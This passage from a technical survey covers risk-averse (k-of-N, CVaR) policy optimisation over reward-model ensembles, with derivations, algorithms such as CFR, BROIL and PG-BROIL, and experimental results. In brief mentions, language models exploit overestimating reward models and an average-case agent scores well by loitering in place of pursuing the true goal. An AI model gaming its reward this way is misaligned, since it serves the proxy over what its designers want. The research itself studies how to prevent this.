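Suppose an agent puts 85% of its belief on reward models that predict 1 for guessing "six" and 15% on models that predict 0, and all of them predict 0.25 for asking for help. Under 1-of-10, guessing scores 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20, so the agent asks for help. Now suppose these models make up only half of its belief, and the other half predict 1 for both actions, which gives no reason to favour either. Guessing now scores 0.925¹⁰, or about 0.46, but help still scores about 0.25, because ten draws almost always include at least one model that predicts 0.25 for it, so the agent guesses.

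The reversal becomes a practical problem if the agent learns something before it acts. Suppose it will find out which half of the belief is correct. Its best plan in advance is to guess, but if it then learns that the disputed half is correct, it will want to ask for help. An agent that foresees this change of mind, and cannot commit to the original plan, would give up as much as 0.2 in value to avoid the information. An expected-utility maximiser would never give up value to avoid free information in a situation like this.

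Other rank-based measures have the same problem. Bielecki, Cialenco and Liu (2023) note in *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures and dynamic performance measures* that, apart from the plain mean, no measure of this kind is strongly time consistent when it is reapplied as information arrives. Under a strongly consistent measure, two prospects that are certain to look equally good tomorrow also look equally good today. They also give a two-step example in which a prospect looks worse when judged one stage at a time than when judged all at once.

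An agent can avoid such reversals by choosing a whole policy in advance and sticking to it, as in k-of-N training. The reversals can return if the agent re-optimises after each observation, or if someone updates the reward models and retrains the agent.

### Caution as doubt about the belief

Daniel Ellsberg observed in 1961 that many people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on an urn whose proportions are unknown, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because if red is less likely than one half, black is more likely than one half. Economists call this preference *ambiguity aversion*.

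Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed *maxmin expected utility*, a theory of such choices, in 1989. The agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. If utility is linear in reward, this is the same as the adversary's formula. CVaR at level k/N is then maxmin expected utility for an agent who thinks the right probability of any reward model could be up to N/k times the one in its belief. Föllmer and Weber (2015) describe strong connections of this sort between risk measures and theories of preference in their survey *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*.

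The same score, and so the same behaviour, could therefore be justified for two different reasons. On Yaari's reading, the agent trusts its belief but gives more weight to worse-ranked outcomes. On Gilboa and Schmeidler's, the agent does not fully trust its belief, and N/k measures how much error it allows for.

If the environment's dynamics are known and the agent can mix policies freely, then under mild technical conditions the minimax theorem implies that the best k-of-N policy also maximizes expected utility under some more pessimistic belief available to the adversary. A single choice by a k-of-N agent therefore never looks irrational by itself, because an observer could explain it by such a belief. Only a pattern of choices, like the reversal above, would show that no single belief accounts for them all.

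### The argument for averaging

The main objection to k-of-N is that putting extra weight on the worst models counts the badness of bad outcomes twice. The objection assumes that reward already measures everything the designer cares about. In expected utility theory, a utility of 0.5 is by definition exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 1, so if an outcome is especially terrible, its utility should already be low enough to reflect that. Uncertainty about the reward function is one more lottery, in which the agent gets 0 if one model is right and 1 if another is. If the agent's belief is also correct, the best policy is the one with the highest mean value, which is the average-case policy.

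An agent that ignores this argument can lose a lot of reward. In the shoe example, the average-case agent expects 0.62 from guessing, while the worst-tenth agent accepts 0.25. If the belief is right, the worst-tenth agent gives up more than half of the available reward on such images.

A defender of expected utility would reply to Chen and Bowling that anyone who trades average utility for safety has shown that the numbers were not utilities. In practice, rewards often aren't utilities. A designer may assign them by rough judgement, and training a reward model on comparisons does not ensure that a score of 2 is worth the same as an even chance of 1 or 3. But this objection supports correcting the scale, for example with a concave function that makes very low rewards count for more, rather than weighting reward models by rank.

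Risk aversion is easier to defend in Chen and Bowling's medical example, where the models describe different patients and a policy's worst tenth represents real people who would do badly under it. Fairness may be a reason to give those people priority, even when the average is known exactly. Eberlein and Madan make a similar distinction in finance. They accept expected utility as a sound criterion for a single investor, but note that fund managers often invest for large groups and may want a portfolio that many different clients would approve. This defence could also apply to an ensemble whose members represent different people's preferences, but not to one whose members differ only in their random seeds, since at most one of those members can be right and the others don't represent anyone's interests.

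### If the belief is wrong

The objection also assumes that the belief is correct, and ensembles whose members differ only in random seed tend to understate uncertainty. When the dynamics are known, understated uncertainty alone doesn't justify caution, because an average-case agent uses only the mean of its belief. It goes wrong only if that mean is wrong, unless it can gather information before choosing, in which case the spread also matters.

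In the shoe task, an average-case agent that valued each digit action at the sensible figure of about 0.1 would ask for help without any risk aversion. If an average-case agent guesses a digit instead, the mean of its belief about that digit's value is too high. A better belief would help, such as one whose predictions return to 0.1 on unfamiliar images. Brown and colleagues likewise suggest better Bayesian modelling where good priors are lacking.

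When nobody knows how to improve the belief, the adversary's formula justifies caution under one condition. If the ensemble may understate the probability of any reward model by a factor of up to N/k, and nothing more is known, then maximising CVaR at level k/N gives the highest guaranteed expected value. This condition is demanding, because designers rarely have evidence for a particular factor, and a reward function that no ensemble member resembles has probability zero, which no factor can increase.

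### The optimizer's curse

The agent's belief can also be misleading because the agent chooses the option with the highest estimated value. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this problem in 2006 and called it the *optimizer's curse*. Even if each option's estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly because its value was overestimated. The agent should therefore expect the option it chooses to be worth less than estimated.

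In the shoe example, suppose each of the ten digit actions is really worth 0.1, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the best-looking digit appears to be worth about 0.25, the same as help, even though no individual estimate is biased. Overoptimisation in language models is partly the same effect, since choosing the best of many responses favours those that the reward model scores too highly.

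Averaging over an ensemble reduces errors that differ between members, but not errors that all the members share. If the errors of ten reward models are independent, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of only 0.03. The best-looking digit then appears to be worth 0.15, so the agent asks for help when k = N.

A k-of-N policy with k < N also counteracts the curse, but only roughly. If the belief about an option's value is normal, its 1-of-10 score is 1.54 standard deviations below its mean. This exactly cancels the average inflation from choosing among ten options if the spread of the ensemble equals the typical error of its mean. The inflation is only 0.56 standard deviations with two options, so 1-of-10 corrects too much, but it rises to 2.51 with a hundred options, so 1-of-10 corrects too little.

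Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse is to combine each estimate with a prior, which pulls noisy estimates towards what was plausible beforehand. If the resulting belief is a correct posterior, the curse disappears, because an option's posterior mean does not depend on whether the agent later selects it. So the curse is a reason to correct the estimates, but it does not support risk aversion for its own sake.

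### Whether ambiguity aversion can be reasonable

The remaining defence is that caution is reasonable even if the belief is the best one available. When 62% of an agent's networks favour a guess about a shoe, the figure comes largely from how their random initial weights extrapolate. Someone who is 62% confident after watching many similar guesses succeed has better evidence, and an agent that treats both figures as equally good grounds for a bet ignores this difference. On this view, an agent with little evidence should have a set of beliefs, and it is sensible to choose a policy that does acceptably under all of them.

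Of these replies, only this one justifies aversion to uncertainty in itself. Critics object that such an agent can change its mind as it learns and may even pay to avoid information, as in the example above. They also object that the set of beliefs needs its own justification. In k-of-N, k and N determine that set, and people usually choose them without deriving them from the quality of the evidence. The first objection is weaker for an agent that commits to one policy before deployment than for one that keeps learning and replanning, but the second applies to both.

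Someone who rejects ambiguity aversion can still have a practical reason to use k-of-N. A cautious policy is the best response to some belief more pessimistic than the one the ensemble represents. If the ensemble overrates unfamiliar actions, that pessimistic belief may be closer to the truth, and the cautious policy will then have a higher expected true reward. The right amount of caution then depends on how far the ensemble overrates the actions it scores highest, not on anyone's taste for risk. Designers can measure that error wherever they know the true rewards.

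## How a k-of-N policy is computed

Once a designer has chosen k and N, an algorithm has to find the policy with the highest score. The difficulty depends on how the objective weights the percentiles.

### Why a single percentile is hard to optimise

Chen and Bowling cite a proof by Erick Delage and Shie Mannor that optimising a single percentile is NP-hard for general beliefs, even when the task lasts only a few steps. No algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the problem's size unless P = NP.

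Optimising a percentile is difficult because it involves choosing which reward models to ignore. With 100 equally likely models, optimising the 25th percentile means finding the policy that maximises the value reached under at least 75 of them. If the 25 models to ignore were known, the agent would only have to maximise its lowest value over the other 75, which is easy, but there are about 2 × 10²³ ways to choose 25 models out of 100.

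Improving the policy in small steps doesn't avoid this problem. Let policy A be worth 1, 1 and 0 under three reward models, and let policy B be worth 0, 1.2 and 1.2. Their medians are 1 and 1.2. If an agent starts at A and gradually mixes in B, its median falls to 0.55 before climbing to 1.2, so a search that accepts only improvements never leaves A. By contrast, the lowest of the three values rises from 0 to a single peak of 0.55 and then falls back to 0, so a search that follows the slope will find the peak.

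The same is true of any weights that never increase with rank, because such scores are coherent and a mixture of two policies never scores below the average of their separate scores. When the dynamics are known, the score is therefore a concave function of the shares d_π(s, a), so it has no local peaks below its highest point.

Chen and Bowling's Theorem 3 requires a density that never increases and consists of finitely many pieces with bounded slope, as the density for exact CVaR does. An algorithm can then find a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the range of rewards, the number and steepness of the pieces, and the inverse of the permitted error. The time is also polynomial in the number of steps if only the rewards are uncertain, but if the transitions are uncertain too, the result holds only for a fixed number of steps.

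The proof replaces the density with a step function and approximates each step by a k-of-N density with a large N. In each round, the algorithm picks one of these k-of-N objectives at random to work on. With the proof's sample sizes, it draws 512,000 models per round to keep the error below a tenth of the range of possible values. The theorem therefore shows that the problem is tractable in principle, but it does not give a practical method for every density. The k-of-N objectives themselves do not need this approximation.

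How hard a policy is to compute also depends on the belief about the rewards. Delage and Mannor found an efficient method for optimizing a single percentile when the uncertain rewards follow a normal distribution, but there is no reason to expect the rewards from an ensemble of neural networks to follow one.

### A game with a hidden reward model

Chen and Bowling find the k-of-N policy by treating the problem as a two-player zero-sum game, where whatever one player gains the other loses. It has four stages:

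1. Chance draws N models from the belief.
2. An adversary looks at all N and keeps k of them.
3. Chance picks one of those k, each with equal probability.
4. The agent acts until the task ends, and the chosen model determines its payoff.

The agent observes the states it visits but never learns which models were drawn, kept or picked, so it has to use the same policy whatever happened in the first three stages.

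If an adversary knows the agent's policy, its best response is to keep the k reward models under which the policy scores lowest. The agent's expected payoff then equals the policy's k-of-N score. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Because the game is zero-sum, the agent's equilibrium strategy has the highest possible payoff against an adversary that plays its best response, so it is a k-of-N policy. If neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, the agent's policy has a k-of-N score within 2ε of the best possible.

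Researchers had already built powerful solvers for games with hidden information, such as poker, but in this game the two players' strategies differ greatly in size. The agent's strategy is an ordinary policy, which fits in a table, while the adversary needs a decision for every possible set of N models, and there may be infinitely many sets. Chen and Bowling use a variant of a poker algorithm, called CFR-BR, that never stores the adversary's strategy. Each round, it computes the adversary's best response only for the N models drawn, which takes N evaluations of the policy and a sort.

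### Regret matching, step by step

In the game, the agent updates its policy using *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR). The *regret* for an action is how much better the agent would have done by taking that action instead of following its policy. CFR keeps a running total of regret for every action in every state, and shifts probability towards actions with positive totals. The word "counterfactual" comes from the original version, which values each action as if the agent had been trying to reach the decision point where the action is available.

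The version in Mohammedalamen and colleagues starts with a policy that chooses every action with equal probability, and sets all regret totals to zero. Each round t then goes as follows:

1. Draw N reward models from the ensemble.
2. Calculate the value of the current policy π_t under each.
3. Keep the k models with the lowest values and average their rewards into one reward function, r_t.
4. For every state s and action a, calculate the value of taking a once and then following π_t, and subtract the value of following π_t from the start. Both values use r_t.
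5. Add the difference to the running total R(s, a).
6. Set the new policy by *regret matching*:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) = \frac{\max(0,\ R(s,a))}{\sum_{b}\max(0,\ R(s,b))}$$

If no total in a state is positive, the agent goes back to choosing each action there with equal probability. Regret matching has no learning rate to tune. Chen and Bowling's original algorithm picks one of the k worst models at random in step 3 instead of averaging them. When only the rewards are uncertain, the two versions make the same update in expectation, but averaging is less noisy.

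The procedure leads to a k-of-N policy even though the k worst models change between rounds. Each round uses the models that are worst for the agent's current policy, and these need not be the worst for another policy. Any other policy's average value over the rounds is therefore at least its own k-of-N score, up to sampling noise. If the agent's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, its average value is, in the limit, at least as high as that of every other policy, including the best k-of-N policy.

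### An example with four models

Suppose an agent must either act or ask for help. Four reward models predict rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.0 for acting, and all four predict 0.25 for asking. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agent uses these same four models in every round instead of drawing new ones.

Under 4-of-4, acting scores the mean of all four predictions, 0.575. Under 2-of-4, it scores the mean of 0.6 and 0.0, which is 0.3. Under 1-of-4, it scores 0.0. Asking for help always scores 0.25, so the agent should act under 4-of-4 and 2-of-4 and ask for help under 1-of-4.

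Regret matching starts by acting with probability one half. Under the four models, this policy is worth 0.575, 0.525, 0.425 and 0.125. For 1-of-4, only the last model counts. Acting is worth 0.0 under that model, so its regret is 0.0 − 0.125 = −0.125. The regret for help is 0.25 − 0.125 = +0.125. Help has the only positive total, so in the next round the agent always asks for help. The other two objectives start from the same policy but count more models:

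| Objective | Value of acting under r₁ | Value of the even policy | Regret for acting | Regret for help | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-4 | 0.575 | 0.4125 | +0.1625 | −0.1625 | always act |
| 2-of-4 | 0.300 | 0.275 | +0.025 | −0.025 | always act |
| 1-of-4 | 0.000 | 0.125 | −0.125 | +0.125 | always ask for help |

The algorithm reaches the right policy after one round here, but it may not stay there. A policy that always asks for help is worth 0.25 under every model, so all four models tie for worst in the second round of 1-of-4. If the algorithm breaks the tie by choosing the model that predicts 0.0, the policy stays the same. If it chooses the model that predicts 0.9, the total regret for acting rises by 0.65 to 0.525, and the agent acts with probability 0.81 in the third round. The model that predicts 0.0 is then the worst again, and the probability of acting falls over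 the following rounds to 0.59, 0.44, 0.29, 0.08 and finally 0. These swings shrink over time because each new regret becomes small relative to the sum of the old ones.

Drawing four models with replacement from these four would make the 2-of-4 and 1-of-4 objectives less cautious, as in the earlier comparison with CVaR. Acting would score about 0.36 under 2-of-4 and 0.20 under 1-of-4, but the choices would stay the same.

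An implementation that follows the pseudocode printed by Mohammedalamen and colleagues can give a different answer from regret matching, because one line handles negative regrets differently. It replaces each round's regret with zero if it is negative, *before* adding it to the total, whereas regret matching adds negative regrets too and ignores only negative totals. Suppose the agent draws just one of the four models in each round, which is the 1-of-1 objective. It should always act, since 0.575 exceeds 0.25. With the printed line, each draw of the model that predicts 0.0 adds to the total for help, and no later draw subtracts from it, so the agent would settle at acting about 71% of the time. The line may be a misprint, since Mohammedalamen and colleagues state that their experiments used regret matching, and their proofs assume it.

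### How many rounds the guarantees require

Chen and Bowling's guarantee for tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, concerns the policy from a randomly chosen round. With probability at least 1 − p, that policy is within ε of the best k-of-N score if the number of rounds is

$$T = \left(1+\frac{2}{\sqrt p}\right)^{2}\frac{16\,H^{2}\Delta^{2}D^{2}|A|}{p^{2}\varepsilon^{2}}$$

Here Δ is the range of possible rewards, |A| is the number of actions and D is the number of decision points (situations for which the policy stores separate probabilities). The formula doesn't contain the size of the belief, the size of the adversary's strategy or N, which affects only the work per round.

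The bound is very pessimistic. For the single choice between acting and asking for help, with rewards between 0 and 1, a permitted error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.1, it requires about 17 million rounds. It is useful for showing how the work grows, which depends most on D.

When only the rewards are uncertain and the agent does not observe them while acting, it learns nothing from its history about which reward model is right. The policy needs to depend only on the current state and the number of steps left, so D is at most the number of states times H. When the transitions are uncertain, the best policy may depend on the whole history. In Chen and Bowling's diabetes problem, this raises D from 27 to 6,813, and with 10 steps instead of 3, D would be about 70 trillion. Chen and Bowling point out that many medical treatment problems have only two or three decision stages, so the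 method remains usable for them.

Standard game solvers assume that a player remembers everything it has seen, so they may not work for a policy that ignores its history. Chen and Bowling rely on a result showing that CFR still works if the forgotten information does not affect future rewards or transitions, the opponent never knows it, and the player never recovers it. These conditions hold when only the rewards are uncertain.

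### Tasks with no fixed end

A task like driving has no set last step, so a policy that depends on the number of steps left makes no sense for it. Mohammedalamen and colleagues extended the method to such tasks in October 2025, assuming the agent knows the transitions. The extension is also a chapter of Morrill's earlier doctoral thesis, *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* (2022). In the extended method, the decision points are the states, and ordinary expected returns replace counterfactual values.

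The proof depends on a standard identity called the performance difference lemma. For any policies π and π′ and any starting state s,

$$v_s(\pi'; r) - v_s(\pi; r) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,q_S(A, \pi; r) - v_S(\pi; r)\,\big]$$

The state S is drawn from the discounted distribution of states that π′ visits after starting in s, and π′ chooses the action A. The term q_S(A, π; r) is the value of taking A in S and following π afterwards. The right-hand side averages the same differences that CFR adds up in step 4. If the agent has little regret for every action in every state, no other policy can be much better overall, whichever states it visits.

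Let U be the largest possible size of a reward. With probability at least 1 − p, the best policy that the algorithm produces in T rounds is within ε_T of the best k-of-N score, where

$$\varepsilon_T = \frac{2U\sqrt{|A|}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{T}} + 4U\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/p)}{T}}$$

The second term accounts for randomness in sampling reward models. For any q between 0 and 1, a policy from a randomly chosen round is within ε_T/q of optimal with probability at least (1 − p)(1 − q).

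The error shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. It also grows as γ approaches 1, because small mistakes in each state can add up over a longer effective horizon. In Mohammedalamen and colleagues' driving task, with five actions and γ = 0.99, the bound after 100 rounds is more than 45U, which is uninformative because every policy's value lies between −U and U. Reducing the bound to a tenth of U would take about 21 million rounds. Mohammedalamen and colleagues stopped after 100 because the values had levelled off early and varied little between runs. This suggests that the policies had converged, but the evidence comes from small tasks, and the theorem does not guarantee convergence that early.

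### What limits the method

The algorithm stores a regret total for every action in every state, so it needs a table of states. It also has to evaluate the current policy exactly under each of the N models, because an error in the values could change which models count as the worst k. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call these two requirements a critical limitation of their implementation. The extension also needs known transitions, which they consider a strong assumption.

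Within those limits, optimisation is fast. In the driving task, 100 rounds took about three minutes on an ordinary processor, and 30 runs over six settings of k and N took about 100 minutes. Training the 2,000 reward models took about 833 hours, so once the ensemble exists, trying several values of k and N adds little time.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues evaluated the policy separately for all N models in each round. They note that the agent could reduce the computation further by calculating once per round how often the policy visits each state, then multiplying those frequencies by each model's rewards.

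Researchers have scaled CFR to large games by replacing its table with a neural network that predicts regrets. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest doing the same for k-of-N and evaluating the worst case approximately. Methods that optimise CVaR have already moved from tables to neural networks.

### BROIL: a linear program for CVaR

Brown and colleagues compute a cautious policy without a game. Their method, BROIL, optimises their blend of mean and CVaR over a fixed sample of reward functions. The weight on the mean is λ, so the method ignores disagreement among the reward functions at λ = 1 and optimises CVaR alone at λ = 0.

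The method is a *linear program*, meaning that it maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints. Solvers can do this exactly and quickly. Its main variables are the shares d(s, a), because a policy's value under any reward function is linear in them. With M equally likely reward functions, the program is

$$\max_{d,\,\sigma,\,z}\ \ \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} v_i + (1-\lambda)\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{\alpha M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\right)$$

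$$\text{with}\quad v_i=\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r_i(s,a),\qquad z_i \ge \sigma - v_i,\qquad z_i \ge 0,\qquad d(s,a)\ge 0$$

Each z_i is the amount by which the policy's value under model i falls short of the threshold σ, or zero if there is no shortfall. The expression in brackets is the definition of CVaR given earlier, with the shortfalls written as separate variables to keep the problem linear.

A further constraint for each state ensures that some policy could actually produce the shares:

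$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,d(s',a')$$

The left side is the time spent in state s. The right side adds the time due to starting there, with probability p₀(s), to the time due to arriving from other states. The solver returns the best shares d(s, a), and dividing each by the total for its state gives the policy.

With the four models from the example, CVaR at level 0.25 is the lowest value. Acting scores 0.575λ and asking for help scores 0.25, so the agent asks for help unless λ exceeds about 0.43. At level 0.5, acting scores 0.3 even when λ = 0, so the agent acts for every λ.

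When the ensemble is small and fixed and the agent ranks all of it each time, the linear program with λ = 0 and α = k/N finds the exact k-of-N policy, so CFR is unnecessary. When the N models are drawn afresh from a larger ensemble, the program would have to cover every CVaR level blended into the k-of-N score. Each level needs its own threshold and set of shortfalls, so the program grows quickly, whereas CFR handles only N models at a time.

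Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a machine-replacement problem. A machine passes through four stages of ageing, and at each stage the owner can replace the parts or do nothing. Replacement costs are fairly predictable. The cost of doing nothing is low on average but has a long tail that grows with the machine's age. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions and used CVaR at level 0.01, which covers the worst 20 of them. With λ = 1, the policy never replaces anything. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaces the parts in the second and third stages and always replaces them in the fourth. The random choice in the middle stages is a hedge, like the earlier coin toss between "six" and "zero". Intermediate values of λ reduced the tail losses considerably and lowered the average return only slightly.

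A second experiment used a grid of white and red cells with unknown penalties. One demonstration showed a route that stayed on white, which suggested that red was worse but not by how much. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions consistent with the demonstration. The average-case policy took a shortcut through red from places the demonstration had not covered. The policy with λ = 0 also went through one red cell, because some of the reward functions penalized white cells too, so a long detour would have scored badly. When Brown and colleagues instead measured each policy's value relative to the demonstrator's, the policies with small λ avoided red completely.

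BROIL had higher expected return and higher CVaR than two earlier methods, one risk-neutral and one that guards against a worst-case reward function. Brown and colleagues measured both quantities on the same 2,000 reward functions that BROIL had optimised against, so the comparison shows that the optimisation works but does not show whether the belief over reward functions was good.

The program scales well for a method based on tables. On a laptop, a grid with 3,600 states took 119 seconds on average. Obtaining the belief over reward functions can be much slower, because the usual way of inferring them from demonstrations solves a planning problem for each candidate. Like k-of-N CFR, BROIL needs a finite list of states and known transitions.

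### Policy gradients for larger problems

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their method, PG-BROIL, represents the policy as a neural network and improves it by gradient ascent, so it can handle continuous states and actions. It learns from trial runs and never needs the transition probabilities. Each update has four steps:

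1. Run the current policy and record the trajectories.
2. Score every trajectory under every reward model, and average the scores to estimate the policy's value v_i under each model i.
3. Find the best threshold σ* by trying each v_i in turn, which is enough because the CVaR formula is piecewise linear in σ.
4. Take an ordinary policy-gradient step, but multiply each model's contribution by its probability and by

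$$\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[v_i \le \sigma^*]$$

The last factor is 1 for models at or below the threshold and 0 for the rest. With four equally likely models, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.25, the model with the lowest value gets 62.5% of the weight and each of the others gets 12.5%. The ensemble adds computation but no extra trial runs, and the runs often take the most resources in reinforcement learning.

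The formula's weights are slightly off when αM is not a whole number. With ten models and α = 0.25, CVaR gives the third-lowest value half weight, but the formula gives it full weight. This difference becomes negligible as the ensemble grows.

The same method would work for k-of-N. For each update, the agent would draw N models and give each of the k lowest-scoring ones a weight of 1/k. The convergence guarantee would no longer hold, because the score is concave in the shares d(s, a) but not in the parameters of a neural network, so gradient ascent can stop at a poor local maximum.

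Javed and colleagues first gave the agent a known belief about rewards. In a navigation task, crossing a grey area gave an average bonus of 5 but carried a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. With a high λ the agent went straight across, with λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the area, and with a low λ it almost always went around. At λ = 0, however, training was unstable. The resulting policy had a lower expected return and a lower CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2, even though the objective at λ = 0 is CVaR alone. Javed and colleagues suspect that the 0-or-1 factor caused the instability, since a small change in the policy can change which models count. They tried a smooth risk measure instead and got similar results.

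Regret matching handles such changes better than a policy gradient does, because its totals include regrets from the models that were worst in earlier rounds, while a policy gradient step uses only the latest set.

Javed and colleagues then inferred the belief from a few human comparisons between demonstrations. The most informative baseline is Bayesian REX, which optimises the mean reward under the same kind of inferred belief and so corresponds to the average-case policy. The table gives means and standard deviations. In each task, PG-BROIL did at least as well on average as the other four imitation methods they tested.

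| Task and measure | Bayesian REX | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting rubbish: pieces collected | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 8.4 ± 0.5 |
| Collecting rubbish: steps in the forbidden area | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Robot arm: steps at the target | 94.5 ± 70.1 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |
| Robot arm: steps in the uncertain area | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 1.7 ± 7.2 |

The more cautious agent, with λ = 0.8, collected five times as much rubbish as the average-case agent. The comparisons left it unclear whether the human valued picking up rubbish or just staying in the permitted area, since the better demonstrations did both. The mean reward function gave the two roughly equal weight, so the average-case agent could score well by loitering. Many individual reward functions in the belief penalised loitering, and PG-BROIL had to do acceptably under those as well. In this case, caution led the agent to pursue the true goal instead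 of a behaviour that was only correlated with it.

In the video game Boxing, the average-case agent ignored the danger of being hit. PG-BROIL beat its opponent by 23.9 points on average, and no other method led by more than 1.7.

These results probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat. For rubbish and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report results for the best value of λ, and picking it that way requires access to the true reward. The robot arm and Boxing results come from only three training runs each, and the difference in time spent at the robot arm's target is small compared with its spread.

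### Work on CVaR gradients since then

More recent research on CVaR policy gradients mostly addresses a different problem, in which the reward function is known and the risk comes from chance. The agent therefore optimises its average return over the worst *trajectories*, not over the worst reward models. Luo and Delage (2026) explain why this is inefficient in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. At level 0.1, an agent that collects 20 trajectories learns from the worst two and discards the other 18, even if they were successful. If the worst trajectories all have the same return, the gradient vanishes.

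Luo and Delage's remedy is to write the objective as a weighted sum of two equivalent expressions, CVaR itself and the average of all the percentiles in the tail. An agent can learn the percentile part step by step from every trajectory. In a maze where the short route crosses a cell with a very noisy reward, the plain CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the new method quickly settled on the longer, safer route. In a lunar-landing task with noisy rewards on one side, it was the only method tested that landed on the safe side almost every time. Luo and Delage have not proved that the percentile part converges from an arbitrary start, but its weight can shrink to zero during training, which leaves the ordinary CVaR gradient.

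Percentiles help here because chance acts afresh at every step, so an agent can break the problem into stages. Optimising a single percentile over reward models is NP-hard, and it can't be broken up in the same way because one reward model fixes the rewards in all states at once.

For the same reason, the new method does not transfer directly to ensembles of reward models. It is also less useful for PG-BROIL, which scores every trajectory under every model and discards none. PG-BROIL's weakness is that which models count can change abruptly, and using trajectories better would not fix that. A larger λ or a larger k/N makes the change less abrupt but also makes the policy less cautious.

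## How average, worst-half and worst-tenth policies behave in experiments

Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested k-of-N on the digit task described earlier, three variations of it and a small driving game. In each case they trained the reward networks on familiar situations, then computed policies for unfamiliar ones. On the image tasks, they compared 10-of-10, 5-of-10, 1-of-10 and 1-of-20 with a baseline policy that follows a single network's highest prediction. They averaged the baseline's results over all 2,000 networks.

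Each k-of-N result for the image tasks is an average over ten runs. The runs use the same networks in different orders, so the spread between them shows how much the random draws matter, but not how much the results would change with a newly trained ensemble. Each run uses the policy from the last round, which the convergence theorem does not cover.

### Measuring caution without a right answer

The unfamiliar images are 10,000 pictures of clothing and 20,800 handwritten letters. No digit label is correct for a shoe, and the researchers deliberately defined no reward for these images. They instead counted how often each policy took the action they regarded as cautious. Such results can show that lowering k/N changes behaviour in the expected direction, but not that the agent is better off. True rewards exist only for the familiar digits, so the reward lost through caution can be measured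 only on those images.

Each image task has two versions. In the *all-images* version, the agent has one policy for the whole collection. In the *single-image* version, it computes a separate policy for each image, which makes it more cautious because only that image determines which networks count as the worst. Every network counts in 10-of-10, so the choice of version makes no difference to it, and its results on digits are almost identical in the two versions.

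### Asking for help

The table shows how often the agent asked for help in the basic task, where help always earns 0.25. The single-network figures are calculated from ratios that Mohammedalamen and colleagues report. In the single-image version, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help 46 times as often as the baseline on clothing and 69 times as often on letters.

| Images | Single network | 1-of-20, all-images | 1-of-20, single-image |
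|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | about 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | about 1% | 6% | 68% |

When one policy had to cover all the clothing images, even the most cautious policy guessed a digit on 71% of them and made no guess on the other 29%. The 29% and the earlier 89% come from the same networks and the same values of k and N, so requiring a single policy for all the images made a large difference.

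In the all-images version, the agent's use of help on letters rose only from 3% to 6% as k/N fell. The 3% is higher than the single network's 1%, which suggests that averaging over networks makes the agent ask for help slightly more often even without risk aversion.

Letters are harder to recognise as unfamiliar because some of them look like digits. The paper's main text says that when 1-of-20 doesn't ask for help, the letter usually resembles a digit, but one passage in the appendix says the opposite, that digit-like letters prompt more requests for help. The action frequencies for each letter support the main text. In the single-image version, 1-of-20 labels O as 0 almost every time, I as 1 and S as 5 about 80% of the time, and L as 1 and Z as 2 about 70% of the time. For most other letters, it asks for help at least 70% of the time. J is the exception, since both passages list it as digit-like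 but 1-of-20 asks for help with it about 90% of the time.

Labelling an O as 0 shows that the method responds to disagreement between networks, which is only a proxy for unfamiliarity. It is hardly a failure of caution, though, since the two can have the same shape and nothing in the image indicates that it isn't a digit.

The researchers also changed the reward for asking for help to 0.1 and 0.5. At 0.1 the cautious policies asked for help less often on unfamiliar images, and at 0.5 they asked almost every time. The order of the policies stayed the same.

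### What caution costs on familiar digits

On test-set digits, the all-images policies hardly differ. The share of correct labels is 99.35% for 1-of-20 and 99.39% for 10-of-10. The single-image policies differ more. In the next table, the share of wrong guesses is 100% minus the shares of correct labels and requests for help. The average reward can be calculated from the other columns.

| Single-image policy | Correct label | Help | Wrong guess | Average reward |
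|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | 99.39% | 0.02% | 0.59% | 0.994 |
| 5-of-10 | 99.07% | 0.41% | 0.52% | 0.992 |
| 1-of-10 | 97.95% | 1.72% | 0.33% | 0.984 |
| 1-of-20 | 96.87% | 2.83% | 0.30% | 0.976 |

The paper's main text reports help use on familiar images below 2% for both 1-of-10 and 1-of-20, but its table gives 2.83%. An earlier version by Mohammedalamen and colleagues rounds the two figures to 1% and 2%.

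Accuracy fell from 99.39% to 96.87% because the agent asked for help on digits it would have labelled correctly. Wrong guesses fell by half. Compared with 10-of-10, the 1-of-20 policy made about ten extra requests for every wrong guess it avoided. A request earns a reward of 0.25, so it is better than guessing only if the guess would have been wrong more than three times in four. The 1-of-20 policy is therefore too cautious on familiar digits, though it loses less than 2% of the available reward.

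The results for other help rewards are more surprising. These are again for 1-of-20 in the single-image version:

| Reward for help | Correct label | Help | Wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.83% | 0.00% | 1.17% |
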